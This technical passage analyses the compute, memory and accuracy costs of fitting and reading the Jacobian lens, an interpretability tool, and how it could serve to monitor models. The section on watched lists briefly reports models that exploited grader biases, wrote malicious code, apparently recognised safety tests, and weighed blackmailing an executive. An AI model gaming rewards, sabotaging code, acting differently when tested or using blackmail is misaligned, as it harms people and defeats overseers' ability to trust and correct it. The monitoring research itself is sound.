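Step 2 saves the most compute. Because the backward pass starts from every position at once, the gradient at position t is the sum of that position's effects on itself and all later positions. This sum is enough because the lens uses only the average. On the reference model, the summed version takes 8,192 backward passes, whereas computing a separate Jacobian for each final position of a 128-token prompt would take about a million.

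The formula averages over t′, whereas the procedure sums over it. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026), which applies the lens to a different architecture, writes the sum explicitly. If every pair of positions has equal weight, the two versions differ only by a constant factor, which the normalisation in the readout removes.

One backward pass also gives derivatives for every layer it travels through, whereas differentiating from inputs to outputs would need a separate 8,192 passes for each starting layer. The compute therefore depends on the earliest layer of interest, and including the layers above it takes no extra passes. Each additional target layer, however, needs its own set of backward passes. Wang and Reid fitted a second lens for Qwen3.6-27B that maps early layers to layer 24 instead of to the end, which took about two more hours.

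### The compute for a fit

For P prompts of T tokens each and a model with N parameters in its layers, the backward passes take 2NdTP FLOPs. The forward passes add a negligible 1/d of that.

Gurnee and colleagues use 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each to fit the lens. On the reference model, one backward pass over 128 tokens takes about 18 trillion FLOPs. Each prompt needs one backward pass for each of 8,192 coordinates, which comes to 1.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs per prompt and 1.5 × 10²⁰ for all 1,000. The model could process about a billion tokens of ordinary text with the same compute.

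Fitting the lens takes about 1/43,000 of the compute used to train the model, as much as training on another 350 million tokens. Meta trained the Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens. At 6 FLOPs per parameter per token, that is 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs for 70 billion parameters.

Training and fitting compute both grow in proportion to the number of parameters, so the parameter count cancels out of this comparison. With the default sample, a fit takes as much compute as training on about 43,000 × d tokens, where d is the model's width. The 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model is twice as wide as the reference model and had about the same amount of training text, so its fit takes twice the share of training compute, or one part in 21,000. That fit takes 1.7 × 10²¹ FLOPs, more than eleven times as many as the reference model's. If a developer instead increases the training text in proportion to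 the parameters, the share falls as models grow.

*Dion3* (2026), a paper on training algorithms, estimates fine-tuning times for a model with the reference model's dimensions, assuming that NVIDIA's H100 GPUs reach 40 per cent of their peak of 989 trillion FLOPs per second. At that speed, the fit would take about 100 GPU-hours, or 13 hours on a server with eight GPUs. Pretraining would take over 4 million GPU-hours.

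A lens is specific to one set of weights, and Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Reference Frames*, list the need to refit it at every checkpoint as one of its drawbacks. In a study of how a model develops during training, the fitting compute therefore grows with the number of checkpoints. Still, a hundred fits of the reference model would take only 0.2 per cent of the compute for pretraining.

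### Measured fits

The smallest model with detailed timings is GPT-2 medium, which dates from 2019 and has 24 layers, a width of 1,024 and 355 million parameters. Fitting the lens to it on one L4, a low-power data-centre GPU, took 22.4 seconds per prompt. A run of 100 prompts took 40 minutes, so the default 1,000 would take about 6.7 hours. The compute for 1,000 prompts comes to 8.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs, within 5 per cent of the formula's result for the 302 million parameters in the layers.

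These measurements also support the claim that an activation-only backward pass takes about as much compute as a forward pass. The backward pass used 0.95 times as many FLOPs as the forward pass but took 1.3 times as long, because the software for backward passes runs less efficiently. Overall, the GPU reached only 12 per cent of its peak speed. The software ran eight coordinates at a time, and each batch took about 5 milliseconds plus 9 milliseconds for every layer it passed through, so stopping at the middle layer would save nearly half the time.

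Wang and Reid used the full recipe on Qwen3.6-27B and fitted all 63 layers before the last in about three hours. They ran their experiments on one to three NVIDIA B200 GPUs but didn't specify how many this fit used. For a model of width 5,120, the fit takes about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, or 3.3 quadrillion per second over three hours. That exceeds the theoretical peak of a single B200, so they must have used two or three, and the fit took 6 to 9 GPU-hours. The GPUs ran at no less than half of their peak speed, close to what well-tuned training achieves.

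The largest model with a published timing for fitting the lens is Inkling, a mixture-of-experts model from Thinking Machines with 66 layers and a width of 6,144. Thinking Machines' *Inkling-NVFP4* lists 975 billion total parameters, of which each token uses 41 billion. According to *Inkling J-space lens (n=250, all-layer)*, the fit used 250 prompts of 128 tokens, split between two servers with eight H200 GPUs each. Each prompt took about 526 seconds on one server, and each server ran for 18.6 hours. That comes to about 300 GPU-hours, or 1.2 per prompt.

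At the same rate, 10 prompts would take 12 GPU-hours, which is 45 minutes on the two servers. The default 1,000 would take about 1,200 GPU-hours, or just over three days.

| Model | FLOPs for 1,000 prompts | Hardware | GPU-hours for 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 8 × 10¹⁶ | L4 | 6.7, scaled up from 100 prompts |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 3.5 × 10¹⁹ | B200 | 6 to 9 |
| Inkling | 6.4 × 10¹⁹ | H200 | 1,200, scaled up from 250 prompts |
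| Reference model | 1.5 × 10²⁰ | H100 | 100, calculated at 40 per cent of peak |

Fitting the lens to Inkling takes less than twice the FLOPs of fitting it to Qwen but well over a hundred times the GPU-hours. Hardware explains little of this gap, because the B200s used for Qwen are only a little more than twice as fast as the H200s used for Inkling. The FLOP count for Inkling includes only its 41 billion active parameters, and by that count the H200s ran at about 1.5 per cent of their peak speed.

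The lens's description doesn't explain why. The software may have placed different layers on different GPUs and run them in turn, which would leave seven of the eight idle at any moment. The fit also stored the weights at 4 bits each and had to unpack them for the calculation, which takes time that the FLOP count doesn't include. One unoptimised run implies 1,200 GPU-hours for a model of this kind, and better software could probably reduce that a great deal. The documentation for Anthropic's own code, *jacobian-lens*, describes it as an unoptimised reference implementation that spends most of its running time on the backward passes.

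Memory determines what hardware a fit needs. NVIDIA's *Inkling NVFP4* puts the 4-bit weights at about 592 gigabytes, which is small enough for one eight-GPU H200 server. At 16 bits, the weights would need about 1,950 gigabytes and at least two servers. The saved activations take much less memory because the prompts are so short, about 1.9 gigabytes per prompt for the reference model.

Saved activations limit how many coordinates the software can process together. The passes are usually batched by running several copies of the prompt through the model, each assigned a different coordinate, and every copy needs its own saved activations. Eight copies take 15 gigabytes on the reference model, and 64 take over 120. Longer prompts lower the limit further. *DAPO Math Jacobian matrices*, a set of fitting tools for a 4-billion-parameter model, offers sequences of 1,024 tokens as an alternative to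 128, and advises starting with small batches because the longer sequences are much more demanding. By the formula, they take eight times as much compute per prompt and eight times as much memory per copy.

Fitting is easy to split across machines. Each machine can process a share of the prompts, and a weighted average of their matrices gives exactly the same result as a single long run. Machines can also divide up the coordinates, as *jspace lenses* did for five open models of up to 27 billion parameters.

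*The Jacobian lens*, an online tutorial, reports that fitting the lens on a laptop took about 11 hours, using 100 prompts and a model with 0.8 billion parameters. Most published fits also use far fewer than 1,000 prompts, since experiments suggest that the quality of the lens levels off after relatively few prompts. The five fits in *jspace lenses*, for example, used 75 or 100.

### Reading with the whole vocabulary

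Reading the lens at one layer takes two matrix multiplications. The first, by J_ℓ, takes 2d² FLOPs, or 134 million on the reference model, which is 0.1 per cent of a forward pass over one token. The second, by the output matrix, turns the result into words and takes 2dV FLOPs, or 2.1 billion, nearly 16 times as many as the first. Gurnee and colleagues describe the readout as needing little compute, with one matrix multiplication per layer, which is true of the multiplication by J_ℓ.

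A model with the standard proportions has about 12d² parameters per layer, so a forward pass takes 24Ld² FLOPs per token. Reading K layers takes 2Kd(d + V). As a fraction of the forward pass, the readout therefore adds

K(d + V) / (12Ld)

Another version of this formula, with 24 in the denominator, gives half the true overhead. It counts both a multiplication and an addition for each parameter in the forward pass, but only the multiplication in the readout.

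On GPT-2 medium, which has a vocabulary of 50,257, one layer adds 17 per cent to the compute for each token. Five layers add 87 per cent, and all 24 take more than four times as much compute as the model itself. The reference model fares much better, because its vocabulary is only 16 times its width instead of 49 times, and because it has more layers for the cost to compare with. One layer adds 1.7 per cent, 24 layers add 42 per cent, and all 80 add about 140 per cent. (With the reference model's exact parameter count in place of 12d² per layer, the last two figures are 39 and 128 per cent.)

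If every layer is read, the formula for the overhead reduces to (1 + V/d)/12, which doesn't depend on depth. Doubling the width of the reference model with the same vocabulary would reduce the overhead from 140 to 73 per cent. The overhead can't fall below 8 per cent, because the multiplications by J_ℓ alone add that much.

These percentages apply to each token where the lens is read, and many uses don't need every token. *Silent Alarm* (2026), which compares how well different models recognise dangerous requests, reads the lens once per prompt, at the last position before the answer begins. On a 1,000-token prompt, reading all 80 layers of the reference model at that position adds about 0.14 per cent to the compute for processing the prompt.

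Producing a list of distinct concepts takes far more compute than listing the top tokens. The plain list of top tokens tends to be repetitive. In Wang and Reid's football example, four of the top five entries were spellings of "football", with and without a capital or a leading space. To get distinct concepts, Gurnee and colleagues approximate the vector by a weighted sum of up to about 25 token directions. Wang and Reid's version of this procedure picks the best-matching token, adjusts the weights, subtracts the sum from the vector and searches again. Each search covers the whole vocabulary and takes as much compute as a full readout. On the reference model, 25 rounds at a single layer take 43 per cent of the compute of a forward pass, and 25 rounds at every layer take as much as about 35 forward passes. Wang and Reid found near-identical tokens at 30 to 37 per cent of the places they read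 with the plain list, and at no more than 0.3 per cent with this procedure.

Gu and colleagues' method takes less compute to fit than the Jacobian lens but more to read. They argue that no fixed matrix can capture how later layers process a vector, since that depends on the context, so they send the vector through the model's own remaining layers, with some of the attention replaced by a simple estimate. Fitting the estimates takes one forward pass over 256 short sequences. On the two models they tested, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, fitting a Jacobian lens took 18 and 44 times as long. But each reading in the version they recommend runs two streams of vectors through all the remaining layers. From a middle layer, that takes about as much compute as a whole forward pass, compared with 1.7 per cent of one for the Jacobian lens on the reference model. Reading all 80 layers would take about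 as much compute as 80 forward passes. The method's readings match the model's output much more closely than the Jacobian lens's do, which may justify the extra compute for a single prompt but hardly for continuous monitoring.

### Storing the matrices

Each matrix for the reference model has 67 million entries. At 16-bit precision, the 80 matrices take up about 11 gigabytes, roughly 8 per cent of the memory the weights use. This percentage is the same for larger models of the same shape, because the matrices and the weights both grow as Ld². On a server answering users, 11 gigabytes could otherwise hold the key-value cache for about 33,000 tokens.

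Fitting software normally adds up the Jacobians at 32 bits, which takes twice the space of 16 bits. The published Inkling matrices are still in the 32-bit format and take almost 10 gigabytes for 65 layers. Rounding them to 16 bits would probably do no harm. *Laguna-XS-2.1 J-lens* (2026), a pair of lenses for a smaller model, reports that rounding changes a standard similarity measure by about two parts in a billion.

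An operator could multiply each J_ℓ by the output matrix in advance and skip a step at every reading. This is not worthwhile for the full vocabulary, because it saves only 6 per cent of the compute for a readout on the reference model and increases each layer's stored matrix from 8,192 rows to 128,000. The matrices for all 80 layers would take up about 168 gigabytes, more than the model's own weights.

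More refined lenses can also need more storage. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes one that sorts each layer's activations into eight clusters and averages the Jacobian separately for each. The number of backward passes needn't increase, because they already give a separate gradient for every position, but storage rises to 86 gigabytes on the reference model.

### Watching a list of tokens

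Multiplying the output matrix by J_ℓ in advance does make sense for a small part of the vocabulary. Let u_c be the row of the output matrix for token c. The vector v_c = J_ℓᵀ u_c is that token's direction at layer ℓ, and its dot product with h is the token's score. Gurnee and colleagues use this form to test whether a specific concept is present without ranking the whole vocabulary.

Each score takes 2d FLOPs, so scoring a watched list of C tokens at K layers adds CK/(12Ld) of a forward pass, regardless of vocabulary size. The table compares this with the full readout.

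| Readout at every token | Extra compute, GPT-2 medium | Extra compute, reference model |
|---|---|---|
| Whole vocabulary, 1 layer | 17% | 1.7% |
| Whole vocabulary, 5 layers | 87% | 8.7% |
| Whole vocabulary, 24 layers | 420% | 42% |
| Whole vocabulary, 80 layers | – | 140% |
| 100 watched tokens, 5 layers | 0.17% | 0.006% |
| 1,000 watched tokens, 5 layers | 1.7% | 0.06% |

The list also takes little memory. The directions for 1,000 tokens at five layers of the reference model take up 82 megabytes, and the software doesn't need the matrices after it has computed the directions.

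When reading takes this little compute, the one-off fit takes more. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* expects the lens to need very little compute per use once the fitting compute is spread over enough use. With 1,000 watched tokens at five layers, the reference model would have to process about 1.6 trillion tokens before the total compute for reading equalled the compute for fitting. With a full readout at 24 layers, it would have to process only 2.5 billion.

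Elapsed time only loosely tracks these shares of FLOPs. On the L4, GPT-2 medium took 18.3 milliseconds to generate a token for a single user. Watching 100 tokens at five layers slowed generation by about 1.2 per cent, seven times the share of FLOPs. Each operation has a fixed start-up time, so a very short list of tokens takes almost as long to read as a somewhat longer one. Full-vocabulary readouts slowed generation by much less than their share of FLOPs.

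The second result comes from a GPU that was mostly idle. An L4 can read all of this model's weights from memory in about 2.4 milliseconds at 16-bit precision, so it spent most of the 18.3 milliseconds waiting for the software and could do the extra multiplications in that time. A server with many users leaves less idle time, so the FLOP share is a safer guide to the added cost there.

A softmax over only the tokens on a watched list always adds up to 1, even if none of them relates to the text, so a list of words about weapons would produce a confident reading on a question about baking. Monitoring therefore has to use the raw scores. These grow with the length of h, and correcting for length as the full readout does requires J_ℓh, which the shortcut doesn't compute. Gurnee and colleagues sometimes use the cosine similarity between h and v_c, which removes the effect of length with one more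 dot product.

### What a watched list misses

With a list, an auditor can only find concepts that someone thought to include, and much of the interest in the lens comes from words nobody was looking for. Gurnee and colleagues examined a model that had learned in training to exploit the biases of the system grading it, and the lens showed "reward" and "bias". In a model trained to write malicious code, it showed "secretly" and "trick". During some safety tests it showed "fake" and "fictional", which suggested that the model had recognised the test. An auditor might well have listed "secretly" in advance, but "bias" is a less obvious choice and so common in innocent contexts that it might have caused constant false alarms.

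A watched list also loses the ranking. In a full readout, an analyst can see that a word came first out of 128,000 and which other words ranked near it. A watched list gives only a score for each word, so the operator has to set a threshold for each one by testing it on ordinary text.

The lens scores each token separately, and "football", "Football" and the same words with a leading space are all different tokens. A list of 1,000 tokens may therefore cover only a few hundred concepts.

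Many important words have no single token. In one of Anthropic's test scenarios, a model has the opportunity to blackmail an executive, and the lens shows the fragments "black" and "ext". A person reading the full readout can guess what they mean, but a monitor that watched for "black" would also react to every mention of the colour. The full readout has this limitation too, but a list of watched tokens makes it worse by leaving out neighbouring fragments that help identify the word.

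Gurnee and colleagues propose a partial remedy, the template lens, which has a direction for each of about 12,700 common words of any length. To find a word's direction, they run the model on passages that lead up to the word, average the activations at the end of each passage, and compare that average with the averages for other words. They tested both lenses on 126 prompts where the model had to work out an unstated intermediate concept. The ordinary lens did much worse when the concept was several tokens long, while the template lens did about equally well at every length. But the template lens tends to show the answer in early layers instead of the intermediate steps.

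Building each template takes a few hundred forward passes. Fitting a default Jacobian lens for the reference model takes 8.2 million backward passes, but this gives directions for 128,000 tokens, or about 64 passes per direction. The templates therefore take several times as much compute per word. Once they are built, using them to monitor all 12,700 words at five layers of the reference model would add only 0.8 per cent to the compute of a forward pass.

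An operator who keeps the matrices can also combine the two kinds of reading. The software could check the listed concepts at every token and, wherever a score crosses its threshold, run a full readout to show the surrounding words. It could also read a random sample of tokens in full, for some chance of catching concepts that aren't on the list. Reading one token in a hundred at all 80 layers of the reference model would add about 1.4 per cent to the total compute. If an unlisted concept appeared at only one token, the sample would still miss it 99 times out of 100.

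## Experiments on cheaper Jacobian estimates

Fitting the default Jacobian lens to the reference model takes 8.2 million backward passes, one for each of 8,192 coordinates on each of 1,000 prompts. An analyst can reduce that number by using fewer prompts or starting the passes from fewer directions, and can save storage by compressing the finished matrices. All three methods lose some accuracy, and they are only worth using if the resulting lens is still more accurate than the logit lens, which needs no fitting.

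### Fewer prompts

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues fitted lenses to Claude Sonnet 4.5 on samples of 1 to 1,000 prompts. They tested whether each lens could find concepts the model had to work out but did not write, and measured how much the output changed when they removed those concepts from the activations. Lenses fitted on as few as 10 prompts beat both the logit lens and the tuned lens, which applies a linear map at each layer that is trained to predict the model's output. More prompts brought only modest gains. On the reference model, stopping at 10 prompts would cut the compute for fitting from about 100 GPU-hours to one.

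The matrix keeps getting more accurate after the readings level off. On GPT-2 medium, its error fell as one over the square root of the number of prompts, the usual rate for an average of independent samples. At that rate, a lens fitted on 10 prompts has ten times the sampling error of one fitted on 1,000. The true average matrix is unknown, but two lenses fitted on separate sets of prompts both approximate it, so they differ only by sampling error.

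Early layers need more prompts. At the same sample size, layer 4 of GPT-2 medium had about four times the error of layer 20, so it would need about 16 times as many prompts to reach the same accuracy. Early layers also take the most compute per prompt, but they are the least useful. Gurnee and colleagues found the readouts from roughly the first third of the model noisy and largely uninterpretable even with the full sample. Stopping the backward passes there would save about a third of the compute and lose very little.

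A larger sample doesn't reduce the error that comes from using a single matrix to approximate many nonlinear layers. In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) measured this error in Qwen3-8B and found that it shrinks as the starting layer gets closer to the final one. They suggest that this error explains why the lens fails in early layers.

Other changes to the method made little difference. Gurnee and colleagues tried holding the attention weights fixed, taking the median over prompts instead of the mean, and leaving out the first few tokens of each prompt. Differentiating the vector before the last layer instead of after it gave slightly better readings, and fixed attention weights sometimes gave directions with a stronger effect on the output.

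### Random projections

A backward pass can start from any weighted combination of outputs. In the random-projection method, the software picks the weights at random, runs one pass, and multiplies the result by each weight in turn to get an estimate of each row. Take the earlier Jacobian with rows (20, 10) and (1, 2), and let a coin toss decide whether each weight is 1 or −1:

| Weights | Result of the backward pass | Estimate of row 1 | Estimate of row 2 |
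|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (21, 12) | (21, 12) | (21, 12) |
| (1, −1) | (19, 8) | (19, 8) | (−19, −8) |
| Average of both | – | (20, 10) | (1, 2) |

The other two possible tosses, (−1, −1) and (−1, 1), give the same two estimates. The average over all tosses is the true Jacobian, so the method is unbiased, but any single estimate can be far off. Here row 2 comes out as (21, 12) or (−19, −8) instead of (1, 2), because the much larger row 1 gets mixed into it.

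In a matrix with d rows, each estimated row contains noise from the other d − 1. With P projections, the expected squared error is (d − 1)/P times the squared size of the true matrix, where size means the square root of the sum of squared entries. With 32 projections and a width of d = 4,096, the error on a single prompt is about 11 times as large as the matrix itself.

Averaging over prompts makes the method usable. *Q-WAM* (2026), a paper on compressing models that generate actions, uses 12 random projections per input to estimate a related matrix, where exact Jacobians would take 448 passes. According to the paper, the noise from the projections and the variation between inputs average out together, so a large sample of inputs makes up for using few projections on each.

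The lens for Llama 3.1 8B in *jspace lenses* uses 32 projections on each of 1,000 prompts, or 32,000 backward passes instead of 4.1 million. The documentation doesn't compare the result with an exact fit, but the formula gives a rough estimate of the error. If the software draws new weights for every prompt, the projections alone leave an error of at least 36 per cent of the size of the matrix. This would probably not displace the top words in a readout, because the noise is about a third as large as a typical token's score and the top words score well above that.

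Exact Jacobians on fewer prompts would probably be more accurate for the same compute. The 32,000 passes would be enough for exact Jacobians on about eight prompts. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* gives an idea of the error to expect for a model of the same width. Two separate samples of 25 prompts gave results with a cosine similarity of 0.987, where 1 means the same direction. That corresponds to an error of about 11 per cent in each sample, which would rise to about 20 per cent with eight prompts.

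For any compute budget that covers at least one exact Jacobian, exact passes fit the whole matrix with a smaller average error than random projections. With exact passes, the only error comes from variation between prompts. Random projections add noise of their own, and using more prompts doesn't fully make up for it.

Random directions work better for comparing models. The Olmo project uses the same 32 random directions to track the lens across 24 training checkpoints. It stores the 32 resulting vectors without rebuilding the matrix, so rows don't get mixed together. With 25 prompts, this takes 800 passes per checkpoint instead of 102,400.

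### A misleading measure of accuracy

Cosine similarity can make a poor estimate of the Jacobian J look good. Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so J is the identity matrix I, which leaves a vector unchanged, plus the layers' contribution. An estimate that gets this contribution completely wrong still gets I right, which can be enough to produce a high cosine similarity.

*J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* shows how much it matters to subtract the part that passes straight through. A randomly initialised model had a cosine similarity of 0.509 with the fully trained one before the subtraction and 0.008 after it.

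A two-coordinate example gives almost the same number. Suppose that, given the direction (1, 0), the untrained model returns it unchanged and the trained model returns (1, 1.7). The cosine similarity between the two outputs is 0.51, even though the untrained model has learned none of the 1.7 in the second coordinate. Subtracting (1, 0) from both outputs leaves (0, 0) for the untrained model and (0, 1.7) for the trained one.

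Code with a mistake in it can also produce a high cosine similarity. An early version of the Olmo software read the vector entering each layer instead of the one leaving it. Its results still had a cosine similarity of 0.96 with a published lens, and the difference could have been mistaken for sampling noise. The corrected code reached 0.998.

### One vector or a few concepts at a time

An analyst who wants to read only a few vectors doesn't need the full Jacobian matrix. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026) computes the product of the Jacobian and a single vector directly, by differentiating twice. The number of passes per prompt doesn't depend on the model's width, but each new vector needs new passes over all the prompts. If one product takes as much compute as four passes, fitting the full matrix takes less compute after about 2,000 vectors on the reference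 model. The method also requires second derivatives, which fast attention software doesn't support, so the computer has to store all the attention weights.

For monitoring, it makes more sense to fix the concepts in advance and leave the vectors open. *DV-Lens* (Cui, Yu and colleagues, 2026) does this to interpret a model's weights, and the same shortcut works for activations. The paper represents a concept by the average output-matrix row of its tokens, minus the average for the other concepts on the list. A backward pass from this combination gives the concept's direction inside the model, and averaging over prompts gives the same direction as the full matrix would. If some concepts on the list are combinations of others, one pass for each independent direction is enough, and matrix multiplication gives the rest.

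An operator with a list of tokens to watch can skip the full fit, because the list needs only one direction per token at each layer. For 100 tokens and 1,000 prompts, the reference model needs 100,000 backward passes, 1.2 per cent of the default. The directions have no projection noise. But the operator can't run a full-vocabulary readout when a token on the list triggers an alarm, and adding a token later means running all the prompts again. With more than 8,192 tokens, the full matrix takes fewer passes.

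| Fit on the reference model | Backward passes | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| All coordinates, 1,000 prompts | 8.2 million | – |
| All coordinates, 10 prompts | 82,000 | Sampling error ten times as large |
| 100 chosen tokens, 1,000 prompts | 100,000 | Every other token |
| 100 chosen tokens, 10 prompts | 1,000 | Both of the above |
| 32 random projections, 1,000 prompts | 32,000 | Noise of at least 50 per cent of the matrix's size |

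Cui and colleagues also tested how well their readouts predict changes in the logits. In 720 cases across nine models, they changed an activation slightly and compared the predicted changes with the actual ones. The prediction had the right sign for 98 per cent of tokens, but it was much less reliable about which tokens would change the most. Of the 32 tokens predicted to rise most and the 32 predicted to fall most, only 41 per cent were in the corresponding actual group. This overlap was 21 per cent in the earliest layer they sampled and 67 per cent in the latest. A watched list depends mainly on the direction of the effect, so these errors should affect it less than a ranked list of words.

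They then edited the weights along the concept directions to remove, add or swap concepts. These edits changed the model's answer as intended in 31 per cent of cases on average, compared with 3 per cent for random edits of the same size.

### Smaller matrices

A matrix's singular values measure how much it stretches different directions. If a few singular values are much larger than the rest, software can approximate the matrix by keeping only those directions. For a d × d matrix, keeping r directions means storing two d × r matrices, which saves space only if r is less than half of d.

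On GPT-2 medium, the Jacobian lens doesn't pass this test. Depending on the layer, 562 to 858 of the 1,024 directions are needed to account for 90 per cent of the spectral variance (the sum of the squared singular values). Even at 562, the compressed version would take up 10 per cent more space than the original and lose a tenth of the variance. The identity part contributes to this by stretching every direction equally. Compressing only the layers' own contribution might work better, but the GPT-2 measurement covers the whole matrix.

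Averaging Jacobians across prompts can also make the resulting matrix harder to compress. Suppose one prompt's Jacobian stretches only the first of two directions, by a factor of 4, and another's stretches only the second, also by 4. Each matrix has a single important direction, but their average stretches both directions by 2. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*. They also computed 768 exact Jacobians for each of four models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, and found that the singular values of the average can differ greatly from those of the individual matrices.

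In Ostrow and colleagues' theory, a direction survives averaging if its effect on the final vector is large, steady across later tokens, and similar in different contexts. The singular value is the product of these three quantities. Across the 50 leading directions, all three fell much more steeply in Qwen3-14B, the largest of the four models, than in the others. The researchers suggest that larger models may concentrate their consistent directions in a smaller subspace, which would make their lenses easier to compress. However, this result comes from only one layer of one model, and 50 directions out of 5,120 don't show how many are needed to account for 90 per cent of the variance.

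Heavy compression can be enough for coarse measurements. Cui and colleagues kept only 128 directions when computing a measure of how varied a model's weights are. Its ranking of 48 models had a correlation of 0.904 with their ranking on standard benchmarks. But the measure only sorts weights into 32 groups, which requires far less detail than picking the right word from a vocabulary.

### Leaving out position pairs

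Most of the effects between positions that the lens averages are small. Yan and colleagues computed them separately for Qwen3-8B, using 200 text samples, and found two groups of strong effects. Some were the effects of a position on itself or its near neighbours, which mostly concern the next few tokens. Others involved particular positions that influenced many later ones or were influenced by many earlier ones.

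They then built lenses from only the strongest pairs and counted the combinations of layer and position in each prompt where the top ten words included the intermediate concept. Averaged over six tasks, the count was 18.7 for the ordinary lens and 22.1 for a lens built from the strongest 20 per cent of pairs, so most pairs seem to add noise. Keeping 10 per cent did about as well, at 22.0, but keeping 1 per cent reduced the count to 16.5.

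Leaving out the strong pairs of positions improves the lens, but fitting it then takes more compute. The standard method adds the effects together in each backward pass, so it doesn't show which pairs are strong. Measuring the effects separately takes up to 128 times as many passes for a 128-token prompt. Simple rules that don't require measuring the pairs did worse than the ordinary lens. Keeping only the effect of each position on itself gave a count of 17.1, and leaving out only that effect gave 15.0.

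### Comparison with the logit and tuned lenses

Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts, each requiring the model to work out a concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. In one example, the model has to identify Mars before answering "red". They checked how high each lens ranked the intermediate concept at that lens's best layer.

The Jacobian lens came first on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on multi-step factual questions and word associations, and substantial on translation, arithmetic, poetry and misspelled words. In the Mars example, the logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red" in later layers, but gave fragments such as "vah" in earlier ones.

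The tuned lens did worse than both. In the Mars example it skipped the intermediate step and showed "red" from 38 per cent of the way through the model. On the poetry and association prompts, where the next token was a line break or a full stop, it recovered almost none of the concepts.

A lens could find the right word without finding the direction the model uses, and interventions test for this. On the multi-step questions, removing the Jacobian lens's direction for the intermediate concept changed the output about twice as much as removing either other lens's direction. In Claude models of three sizes, swapping one concept for another with the Jacobian lens also changed the answer to match the new concept substantially more often than with the other lenses. These results are stronger evidence than the rankings because a lens can't do well on them just by favouring common words.

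The Jacobian lens's advantage is largest in the middle of the model. Between about 38 and 58 per cent of the way through the layers, it showed intermediate concepts that the logit lens mostly missed. From about 62 per cent on, the logit lens began to show them too, and in the last few layers all three lenses gave the same words. An analyst who needs only the later layers could reasonably start with the logit lens.

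The tuned lens's poor results are also relevant to a possible shortcut, estimating the average Jacobian with linear regression. Yan and colleagues show that if activations followed a Gaussian distribution, the average Jacobian would equal the slope of an ordinary linear regression that predicts the final vectors from the intermediate one. Regression needs no backward passes, and on the reference model, running a million tokens forward takes about as much compute as calculating an exact Jacobian for a single 128-token prompt.

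But activations are far from Gaussian. Ostrow and colleagues note that a few are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic invited, gives a more intuitive reason to expect regression and the Jacobian to give different results. When an activation vector represents basketball, regression predicts what the last layer will represent, including related ideas that later layers have yet to compute. The Jacobian measures which outputs would become more likely if the basketball signal were slightly stronger, which stays closer to what the vector already contains.

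### The failed replication on GPT-2

An independent test on two older models favoured the logit lens. It used 60 new prompts and measured how highly each lens ranked the model's most likely next token. The logit lens ranked this token higher at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. In the early layers of GPT-2 small, the Jacobian lens typically ranked it in the thousands, while the logit lens ranked it in the top 43. Increasing the sample from 30 to 150 text sequences hardly changed the result. Excluding more tokens from the start of each sequence improved the Jacobian lens's ranks by a factor of up to 20, but the logit lens still did better at every layer.

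Gurnee and colleagues had found the same thing on Claude, where their lens was the worst of the three at matching the model's next-token predictions. They call this "a feature rather than a defect" because they want the lens to show what the model is working on, which often differs from the word it is about to write.

That explains the next-token result, but the GPT-2 test also checked tokens up to five places further ahead, and the Jacobian lens did worse there too. On GPT-2 medium, its disadvantage was larger for the later tokens, which is harder to explain for a method that averages over future positions. Still, the lens estimates how a small change to an activation would alter future output, rather than predicting the text that follows. The test also didn't include intermediate concepts or interventions, and earlier research had found that the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2.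 The result is a good reason not to assume that the Jacobian lens helps on small models, but it doesn't contradict the findings on Claude.

The same experiments showed how easily a compressed lens can appear to improve. When the software kept only the largest 1 per cent of the entries in each matrix, the Jacobian lens beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers. But across all 60 prompts, the compressed lens's top choice was always one of the same nine filler tokens, such as commas, which are common enough to score well whatever the prompt is about.

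Another experiment on GPT-2 medium found a possible cause of the poor predictions and a simple fix. The matrix J amplified certain directions, which mostly carried grammar and punctuation, about ten times as much as the part that passes straight through. Replacing J with J + λI, where the analyst chooses λ, reduces the relative weight of these directions. Predictions improved steadily at every layer as λ increased. At layer 12, the adjusted lens scored 0.294 for agreement with the model's next token, compared with 0.275 for the logit lens.

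Some of this improvement is expected, because with a very large λ the identity matrix dominates and the result becomes the logit lens, which was already better on this measure. The result at layer 12 is more interesting because the mixture beat the logit lens itself. The adjustment takes no extra backward passes, but the evidence comes from one small model and small samples. The score also rewards next-token agreement, so the improvement may not extend to intermediate concepts.

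### Replication on a larger model

*A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* replicated the core findings on Qwen3.6-27B. On Claude, swapping the intermediate concept in the middle layers changed the answer much more effectively than swapping the answer itself, but on some of the Qwen prompts, the two swaps worked about equally well.

The reviewer accepts that the Jacobian lens is better than the logit lens, and attributes most of the measured advantage to its use of future tokens. In Anthropic's tests, versions of the lens that use only the current position did slightly better than the logit lens. Including future tokens takes no additional backward passes, so leaving them out would save little compute and lose most of the benefit.

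The reviewer also thinks 10 prompts of 128 tokens are enough for the lens to work well, and are practical even on frontier models. They expect the lens to be moderately useful for suggesting what to investigate in a safety audit, with many false positives and some important omissions. They think errors in the directions will matter more for interventions than for reading, because an edit adds the error to the activation along with the intended change. In Anthropic's sweep, though, the lens computed from 10 prompts also beat the other lenses on the removal test.

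## Experiments comparing attribution patching with exact interventions

Activation patching measures a component's effect directly, by rerunning the model on one prompt with that component's activation taken from another. The analyst usually chooses two closely matched prompts, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and the same sentence with the names swapped, and records the change in the output, such as the change in the log-probability of "Mary". The result is exact for that component and that pair of prompts, so it can be used to check faster estimates.

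### One forward pass per component

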